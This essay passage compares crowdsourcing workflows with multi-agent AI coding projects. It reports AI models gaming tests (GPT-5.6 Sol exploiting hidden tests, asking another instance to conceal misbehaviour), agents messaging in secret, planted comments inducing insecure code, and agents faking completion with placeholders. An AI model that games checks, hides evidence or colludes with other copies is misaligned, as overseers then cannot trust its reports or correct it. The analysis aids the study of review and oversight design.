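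Some of the improvement may have come from careless workers leaving when they saw that there was more to do. After removing people who plagiarized, dropped out early or took long breaks, Dow and colleagues analyzed 49 of the 67 workers without feedback, 36 of the 73 with the researcher's feedback and only 20 of the 67 who assessed their own work. Crowd workers who later judged the same reviews saw no significant difference between the groups.

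Self-assessment improved the writing but was a poor way to grade it. Workers rated their own reviews 7.9 on average, 1.8 points higher than the researcher did, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated.

A developer can easily copy the useful part of self-assessment by giving each instance a checklist and asking it to revise. The instance will not get better from one job to the next, as the self-assessors seemed to, but the checklist can go into every new context. Workers' motives for revising are harder to copy. Workers revised 56.5 percent of their reviews after the researcher's comments and 24.8 percent after their own assessment. Dow and colleagues thought that the comments might have been more concrete, that the attention might have made workers feel more responsible, or that workers feared losing their pay, although the instructions had not tied pay to quality. Of these,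 only the content of the comments can affect an instance.

### What "don't judge your own work" means for copies

Soylent barred workers from voting on passages they had rewritten. People are bad judges of their own rewrites because they want them to win and probably still misunderstand anything they misunderstood while writing. Another person has no such reason to favor the rewrite and, because they know different things, is less likely to share the misunderstanding.

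A fresh copy of the model that did the work has no commitment to the work, but it will tend to share the original's misunderstandings. So a developer needs to know how much of the problem with self-review comes from commitment.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge their own work. In one test, a model wrote a patch, a small change to a program meant to fix a reported fault, and then rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The program's own tests determined whether it was correct. The researchers measured the chance that a model would rate a working patch above a faulty one. This was 0.99 when the model saw the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the researchers asked for the rating as a follow-up in the same conversation, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply.

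The fall came mostly from the models rating faulty patches too highly. The effect could be severe when safety was at stake. In one test, comments planted in the files tricked a model into writing insecure code, and the model was then five times as likely to approve that code when it seemed to be its own.

Just telling a model that it had written the patch changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten in most cases. The bias came from where the patch appeared in the conversation, which a developer can change by copying the patch into a new context. This fits Yan's report that a reviewing agent found more problems when it had not seen the writing agent's context.

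The study also shows how a qualification test can mislead. When the models rated patches by another model, they scored 0.99 in every format, so a developer who tested a reviewer on a fixed set of examples would have missed the problem. However, Khullar and colleagues tested only short, simple tasks, not long agent projects.

#### Can a copy recognize its sibling's work?

Soylent's voters saw the rewrites without the writers' names. Hiding names might not be enough with models if one copy could recognize another's style. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models and found that success at recognizing their own text varied greatly with the kind of text and the way the question was asked.

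Much of the models' apparent ability to recognize their own writing came from a tendency to claim whichever text they thought was better. Strong models therefore did well when the other text came from a weak model, and models did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. But when the researchers trained three models to recognize their own writing, the models also came to prefer it, and in side-by-side comparisons the typical model chose its own text about 25 percentage points more often than before. A fresh copy's preference for its own style is therefore a smaller problem at present than the mistakes the copies share, but training could make it a larger one.

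#### A copy or a different model?

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compared both kinds of reviewer on programs written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows how many drafts had a different result after review. These counts and their reported percentages imply a set of about 116 tasks.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Net change |
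|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

Review by a copy helped GPT-5.5 a good deal, so a copy can be a useful reviewer. Review by Claude helped GPT-5.5 slightly more, but review by GPT-5.5 made Claude's work significantly worse. Claude was the stronger writer on these tasks, which suggests that the reviewer's skill matters at least as much as its independence. A weaker outside model has different blind spots but may also object to correct work.

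The easiest way to separate commitment from shared errors is to give the same work to the original conversation, a new instance of the same model and a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) uses this design for code review, but its records for the same-model half are weak. An agent tool ran those 360 sessions, and a host session copied out the results but not the models' raw replies. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp, so an outsider can't confirm from the files that the sessions were separate.

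Lenient and strict reviewers both did badly in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026). Ten recent models each reviewed 1,090 faulty programs, each paired with a correct program for the same request by the same author. Seven of the models, including all four from Anthropic, accepted between 77 and 95 percent of the faulty programs. The other three, all from OpenAI and including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter but rejected between 41 and 58 percent of the correct ones. The ten models told the two versions apart in only 4 to 19 percent of the pairs.

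A reviewer's usefulness depends on how much more often it rejects faulty work than correct work. For these models the difference was at most 15 percentage points. Soylent's checkers removed about half of the ungrammatical rewrites and a sixth of the good ones, a difference of about 34 points, though spotting bad grammar is a much easier job.

The programs probably had different kinds of fault, which would explain why these results differ from the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues found for a fresh copy. A reviewer can often see from the code that a patch doesn't work. But if the author misunderstood the job, the code may do what the author intended, and a reviewer with the same information has little reason to object. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* limits its conclusion to reviewers with the information given in the experiment.

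### Checks that run as code

A test that runs as a program has the same pass criteria no matter who wrote the work or how late in a long conversation it runs. Khullar and colleagues used such tests to decide which patches were correct, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues replaced model checks with code wherever they could.

A test covers only what somebody thought to include. If an instance misreads a request and then writes both the program and its tests, the tests repeat the mistake and the faulty program passes. An instance may also find a way to pass a good test without doing the work.

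METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains the time horizons METR is known for. A model attempts more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and METR calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

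METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to score better without solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

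The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

- As failures, which is METR's usual rule, they gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Left out, they gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks then had no data.
- As successes, they gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

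METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest figure could be too high, since METR can only count cheating as failure when it detects it, or too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

A crowdsourcing requester faced a milder version of this in the product review study, where 25 of the 207 workers submitted plagiarized reviews. Pay depended only on finishing all six reviews, and copying was the quickest way to do that. The requester found the copies with an automatic web search that workers couldn't interfere with, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol worked in the same environment as its own tests and could reach them.

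### The same symptoms with different causes

The Lazy Turker, the Eager Beaver and the plagiarist all have counterparts among models. Dow and colleagues paid 615 crowd workers to judge product reviews and threw out every judgment made in less than 20 seconds, which left 408 judges. The model reviewers that accepted nearly all the faulty programs were about as useful as the hasty judges, but a developer can't time a model's reading in the same way. Models can also leave written work incomplete, as when Claude 2 left words out of its alphabetical lists.

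Models also do more than they are asked. GPT-5.5's reviews of Claude's code broke 13 working programs, and gpt-3.5-turbo rewrote whole sentences where Soylent's workers had changed a phrase. An Eager Beaver, Soylent's term for a worker who does too much, likewise left a writer worse off than with no help.

Crowd workers and models take shortcuts for different reasons. A crowd worker who copies a review earns the same money in less time and presumably knows it. Bernstein and colleagues thought that both the Lazy Turker and the Eager Beaver were also trying to show that they had finished. A model earns no wage. Its habits come largely from training, in which developers have it attempt many tasks, score the results, often automatically, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behavior more common. If a shortcut scores well, training makes it more likely, whether or not anybody intended that.

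METR says the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. A vague task page had a similar effect on crowd workers, so Soylent's clear instructions and narrow tasks are worth copying. Threats about pay are not worth copying, because pay was a crude way to control quality even with people. Dow and colleagues cite research in which raising pay eventually lowered quality because workers rushed.

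When a requester rejects a crowd worker's answer, the worker loses money and some reputation, and may take more care next time. If not, the requester can block that worker. Rejecting an AI instance's answer only discards some text, and the next instance is just as likely to cheat.

A program that starts new instances until one passes a test risks accepting a fake result. Suppose a model solves a hard task honestly in 10 percent of attempts and fools the test in 2 percent. One in six of the results that pass will be fake. If the task is harder and honest success falls to 1 percent, two in three will be fake, even though the test and the model's rate of cheating are the same. A requester who kept hiring new people would have the same problem at first, but could remove known cheats from the pool.

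Developers can do more by keeping the tests and expected answers where the instance can't read or change them. They can also train the model not to cheat, but if models after GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse.

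METR also notes that, among the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of its misbehavior. This matters for any workflow where copies of a model review each other's work, since a reviewer usually reads everything the author wrote, including any comments addressed to the reviewer. Soylent's voters saw only the competing rewrites, and the writers had no way to ask them for favorable treatment.

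### Workers who were supposed to be alone

Soylent and CrowdForge treated workers as having no contact with one another, and Mechanical Turk gave them no way to talk on the site. Gray and colleagues found that many workers talked anyway, by phone, on Facebook and web forums, and in person.

In 2014, the researchers posted a task that asked workers to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. Of the 4,856 responses, 41.3 percent came through an online forum and 36.0 percent through searching Mechanical Turk. The task paid 25 cents for less than a minute's work, so people had an unusually good reason to pass it on. The forum share was higher still in the busiest periods, so workers who arrive together may well come from the same forum.

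Besides sharing links to tasks, some workers got help doing them. In a survey covering Mechanical Turk and three other platforms, about 10 percent said that when they did not understand a task's instructions, they usually asked on a forum or asked a friend or relative who also did crowd work. One married couple passed tasks to each other, with the wife taking the language tasks and the husband, who worked in graphic design, taking the visual ones. One mother asked her sons to help her sort search terms.

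Gray and colleagues point out that shared answers can skew a majority vote. Soylent's rule against voting on your own work had a similar gap, because the program could bar a worker's account but not someone working alongside them. With thousands of workers on the site, this would rarely have affected any given paragraph. It matters more when a small group does most of a requester's tasks.

Much of the collaboration made up for what the task pages lacked and gave workers a shared memory that the workflows did not provide. Experienced workers taught new ones how to search, how to manage their time and what unfamiliar American terms meant. Requesters were slow to answer questions, and one worker said that "asking friends is easier".

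Isolation can fail with agents as well. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a shared board that nobody had authorized. Mechanical Turk had no record of its workers' phone calls, but agents communicate through computer systems that can keep logs, so developers who read those logs are better placed than requesters to notice such contact.

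Gray and colleagues proposed two kinds of crowd work, one open to groups and one reserved for tasks that need independent answers, with instructions that explain why. They did not think requesters should try to stamp out collaboration. The same split would suit agents. Several instances searching a set of files can share what they find with little harm, but instances that vote on an answer or review one another's code should work separately.

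## How long-running agent projects have been organized

When a project lasts for days, its developers also have to decide who divides the work and how a new instance learns what earlier ones did. The builders of five projects from 2025 and 2026, four of which produced software, have published accounts of their decisions.

### The five projects

The exception is a research tool that answers questions by searching the web. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent plans the search, starts other agents to investigate parts of the question, and combines what they find.

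Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) covers software projects too long for one context window, and compares the problem to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the last shift. A harness is the program that runs a model, starting instances and controlling what they can see and do. In Anthropic's harness, the first instance sets up the project and each later instance adds to it.

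In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler without a lead agent.

At Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, hundreds of agents spent about a week building a web browser. Lin reported the first results in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and described the designs that Cursor tried and dropped in *Towards self-driving codebases*. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* covers a second project, rebuilding the database program SQLite.

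In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig's allows. Sumner did much of the work with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

| Project | Instances at once | Who divides the work | What a new instance can read | What checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
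| Research tool | Usually 3 to 5 besides the lead agent, sometimes more than 10 | The lead agent | Instructions from the lead agent | During development, a model acting as judge and human testers |
| Shift-style harness | One | The first instance, which lists the features | The feature list, a progress file and the code | Tests that operate a web browser |
| C compiler | 16 | Each instance picks its own task | Progress files and a list of claimed tasks | Test suites and an established compiler |
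| Cursor's browser and database | Hundreds, for the browser | Planner agents | A planner's task; for the database, also a shared guide and design documents | For the database, reviewing agents and a hidden test suite |
| Bun | Up to 64 | Sumner, with software that handed out files and errors | A porting guide and a table of rules for memory | Two reviewers for each writer, and Bun's existing tests |

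### Who divides the work

Lin first asked a single agent to plan a browser, then repeatedly told it to keep going. It lost track of the work and often stopped to announce success. Cursor later gave many agents equal roles and let them claim tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, but agents kept the lock too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

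The agents also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Soylent's Lazy Turkers did much the same when they could choose what to fix. Cursor's remedy, like Soylent's, was to have someone other than the worker choose the task.

Carlini let agents choose their own tasks, which worked for most of the project. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to the project's repository in Git, a version-control system that stores every change to a program and lets people merge changes they have made separately. If two agents claimed the same task, Git blocked the second claim and that agent had to pick another task. Each task had its own file, so agents didn't have to wait for a lock as Cursor's agents did. Hundreds of failing tests also made it easy for agents to find a useful next task.

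This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, because that was one large job. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got around this with a program that had GCC, an established C compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and gave the rest to the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in the files given to the new compiler, and the program could narrow it down by moving some of them back to GCC. Each agent could then work on a different bug. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took another method.

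Cursor's next design had a planner, an executor that carried out the plan by giving tasks to workers, and a judge that decided whether to continue. Lin found it too rigid, because the slowest worker held up the others and the plan could not change partway through. Cursor then had the executor do the planning too. The executor now had nine duties, from exploring the code to merging changes, and it sometimes stopped launching agents, did the work itself or declared the project finished too early.

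Cursor settled on a design in which a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can give part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker takes one task, does it in its own copy of the code and sends back a written report. The root planner doesn't know who has taken a task, and the workers know nothing about the larger project, much as on Mechanical Turk. Turkomatic also divided tasks repeatedly, but its workers left after each step, whereas Cursor's planners stay and read the reports, so they can correct a bad split.

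Planners also need to write clear instructions. In early versions of the research tool, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One agent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then told the lead agent to give each agent a goal, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. It also added rules about team size, because early versions had started 50 agents for simple questions.

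Sumner chose the steps himself and ran them as about 50 workflows. One workflow translated the 1,448 Zig files. Another sorted about 16,000 compiler errors into groups and divided them among 64 instances. CrowdForge had similarly split the work between designer and software.

Sumner first tried the translation on three files. About two minutes into the full run, instances sharing one copy of the code began using Git commands that hid or discarded unfinished work, including one another's. He banned those commands and later split the instances into four groups, each with its own copy.

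### What the next instance reads

ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) reports that when Anthropic's agents lost their memory between sessions, they left features incomplete, repeated work or ended the project too soon. The harness therefore had its first instance write a feature list, a progress file and a start-up script, and create a Git repository. A flag next to each feature recorded whether it passed its tests. According to AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic's team kept the feature list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it. ZhiKe AI's *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive* explains that each later instance worked on a single feature.

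These records serve the same purpose as TurKit's stored results, but TurKit's program saved every answer automatically. An instance that writes its own progress notes can leave something out, and the next instance has no way to detect the omission.

In the Bun project, one instance gave a block of storage a temporary size of 64 entries and left a comment that a later phase would supply the right number. The comment did not create a task for anyone, and no later instance supplied the number. As a result, Bun could store only 270,272 long file names, down from 8.4 million, and some real projects reached the limit.

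Sumner's main records were better protected because he prepared them before the translation began. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other instances then worked out how long the program needed each piece of data, which Rust code often has to state. Two reviewers checked each answer before it went into a table. Sumner also read the guide and the table himself, and all the translators used them as shared standards.

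Cursor had more trouble keeping separate parts consistent. In an early attempt at the database, planners unaware of each other built the same thing in different ways, and the project ended up with three SQL packages. Lin calls this "split-brain design". Cursor told planners to make design decisions themselves and never to give two subplanners the same question. Agents also record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a reference to the document. The compiler checks these references, so a decision is harder to miss than if it appeared only in a progress file.

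Cursor also tested a folder of advice that agents write for one another. The folder's index, which has a length limit, goes into every new agent's context. Lin reasons that because a model's weights don't change during the project, only what surprised an agent is worth writing down.

Workers' reports to planners also include concerns, findings and any departures from the plan, which CrowdForge's workers had no way to pass on.

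Some of these arrangements may be temporary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so the harness began restarting it with a fresh context. Anthropic now cites the need for these restarts as an example of a design assumption that can go out of date as models improve.

### Who checks the work

Sumner had one instance write each piece of code, two others review it and usually a fourth apply their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the change was wrong. They caught errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have made the program free the same memory twice. This fits the finding by Khullar and colleagues that models judge their own work less accurately in the conversation where they wrote it.

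The reviewers also needed to know what counted as a shortcut. When Sumner asked for all the code to compile, some instances replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, and others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

Bun's own tests were a stronger check. They were written in TypeScript, so they could test the Rust version without changes, and they made more than a million checks. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner made sure the tests were actually running before he merged the new code.

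Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust omits from release builds, so the step never ran for users. The translation would look faithful to a reviewer comparing the two versions line by line. All the reviewers were also Claude, so adding more might not have helped.

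Cursor found that when every change had to be completely correct, one typo could halt a large team, with agents dropping their own tasks to fix it and getting in each other's way. Lin chose instead to accept a small, steady number of errors and suggested a final clean-up before release. Cursor also removed an integrator, an agent that had to approve and merge everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

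It later brought back part of that job, and a neutral agent now settles conflicts between workers' changes. Lin wrote in his first post that workers could already resolve these conflicts themselves, but in his post on the database he reported that they were bad at it and tended either to overwrite the other change or to give up their own.

For the database, Cursor tried reviewers that saw a worker's full record, only the output or only the code, and some that ran on different models. No type caught everything, but together they caught more than any one type did. Lin suspects that the combined reviews did a lot to keep quality up, although he did not test them separately.

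The research tool had no equivalent of a compiler or test suite to check its answers, so Anthropic had a model score them for accuracy, completeness and quality of sources. It tried several judges, each responsible for one part of the evaluation, but a single request with one set of instructions was more consistent and closer to people's judgments. Human testers still noticed a problem the automatic scoring had missed: early agents tended to choose pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers.

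A later Anthropic harness described by InfoQ (2026) uses separate agents for planning, writing and evaluation, but people still have to calibrate the scoring at the start.

### What the projects cost and produced

Carlini's compiler took almost 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. It had 100,000 lines of code, could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites. For one type of processor, it relied on GCC for part of the start-up code. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimizations turned off. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who knows compilers well, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

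The Bun rewrite added just over a million lines in 11 days and cost around $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Willison searched the installed Claude Code program and found the names of 563 Rust files, which confirmed that the rewrite is in use.

Cursor's browser also had more than a million lines of code, but Lin writes that it "fell far short of polished software". For the database, Cursor gave agents the 835-page SQLite manual but no source code, tests or internet access. It measured the share of queries in a hidden test suite that the database answered correctly. After four hours, four combinations of models using the latest design scored between 73 and 85 percent, and those using the earlier design scored between 11 and 77 percent. All the runs with the latest design later reached 100 percent.

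With Claude Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, both designs eventually passed every test. The earlier design needed 64,305 lines of code and the latest needed 9,908, so passing the tests did not mean the two programs were equally good.

Costs ranged from $1,339, with Claude Opus 4.8 planning for Composer workers, to $10,565, with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker. In the cheapest run, the planner produced a small share of the text but accounted for about two-thirds of the cost. CrowdForge's science story had similarly combined expert planning with low-paid labor.

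The research tool beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal test, but it used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, compared with four times for a single agent. Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they use enough text to solve the problem. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the controlled comparisons, in which teams often lost to single agents with equal budgets.

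### Crowd, firm or software practice

The table sorts the builders' main choices by their closest precedent. Some would fit more than one.

| Choice | Where it appears | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh instances that start from written instructions | All five projects | Crowd |
| Records kept outside the instances | All five | Crowd |
| Open tasks that any worker can claim | C compiler | Crowd |
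| Separate writers, reviewers and fixers | Bun | Crowd |
| A planner that keeps the goal and can change the plan | Research tool, Cursor | Firm |
| Lasting specialist duties | C compiler, Cursor | Firm |
| Version control | The four software projects | Software practice |
| Automated tests | The four software projects | Software practice |

Cursor's final design combines the first two precedents, with a small firm of planners assigning tasks to what is effectively a crowd. The Bun project is closer to a pure crowd workflow, with Sumner as the requester. He watched the output for most of the 11 days and corrected the workflow instead of the code, as a requester would rewrite a task page after seeing bad answers.

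The C compiler project had no managers, but Carlini gave some agents ongoing duties, such as removing duplicate code, writing documentation or criticizing the design. This ensured that agents also did work that no failing test would have prompted.

Carlini, Lin and Sumner don't mention crowdsourcing, so they probably arrived at similar methods because they had similar workers. Anthropic says it looked to human engineers for inspiration. Lin compares Cursor's layers of planners to the economist Ronald Coase's account of firms, in which the cost of coordination grows faster than the work and organizations settle into tiers. But in his first post, Lin said that not all the ideas Cursor tried from organizational design and distributed computing worked for agents.

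Lin also thinks the resemblance to human software teams may have emerged without specific training, and that this could be a sign that the structure is right. This is weak evidence, because Cursor built the roles into the system after its other designs failed, and the agents did not organize themselves that way when they had equal roles.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

All these accounts come from people with a stake in the result. Carlini works for Anthropic, whose models wrote the compiler, and Sumner discloses that he works there too. Cursor sells coding agents. Developers whose large projects failed have less reason to publish a detailed history, so other projects with the same designs may have failed without anyone describing them.

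The accounts also lack the comparisons needed to choose between a crowd and a firm. Nobody gave the same job and budget to a team with managers and a team without them. Cursor's database test is the best comparison because the models and time limits were the same, but the latest design changed many things at once, so the test shows that the combination worked without showing which changes mattered. Lin also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on their own but graded those runs only informally.

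A large number of changes is poor evidence of progress. With the earlier design, Grok 4.5 agents made 68,000 changes to the database and produced more than 70,000 conflicts in about two hours before Cursor stopped them. With the latest design, agents made about one-seventieth as many changes in the same time and later passed every test.

These methods also have an advantage in software because tests are easy to run. The compiler, the database and Bun were all new versions of existing software, so the builders could compare them with a test suite, a manual or a working program. Carlini says the tests have to be nearly perfect or the agents will solve the wrong problem. The browser was more open-ended, and its first version had a structure that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original instructions. A job with no reference version, such as a flash organization's ambulance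 app, would depend more on somebody noticing that the goal needed to change.

The agents in these projects also worked unusually long without a person stepping in. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a late 2025 study in which 68 percent of agents in everyday use took at most ten steps before a person intervened.
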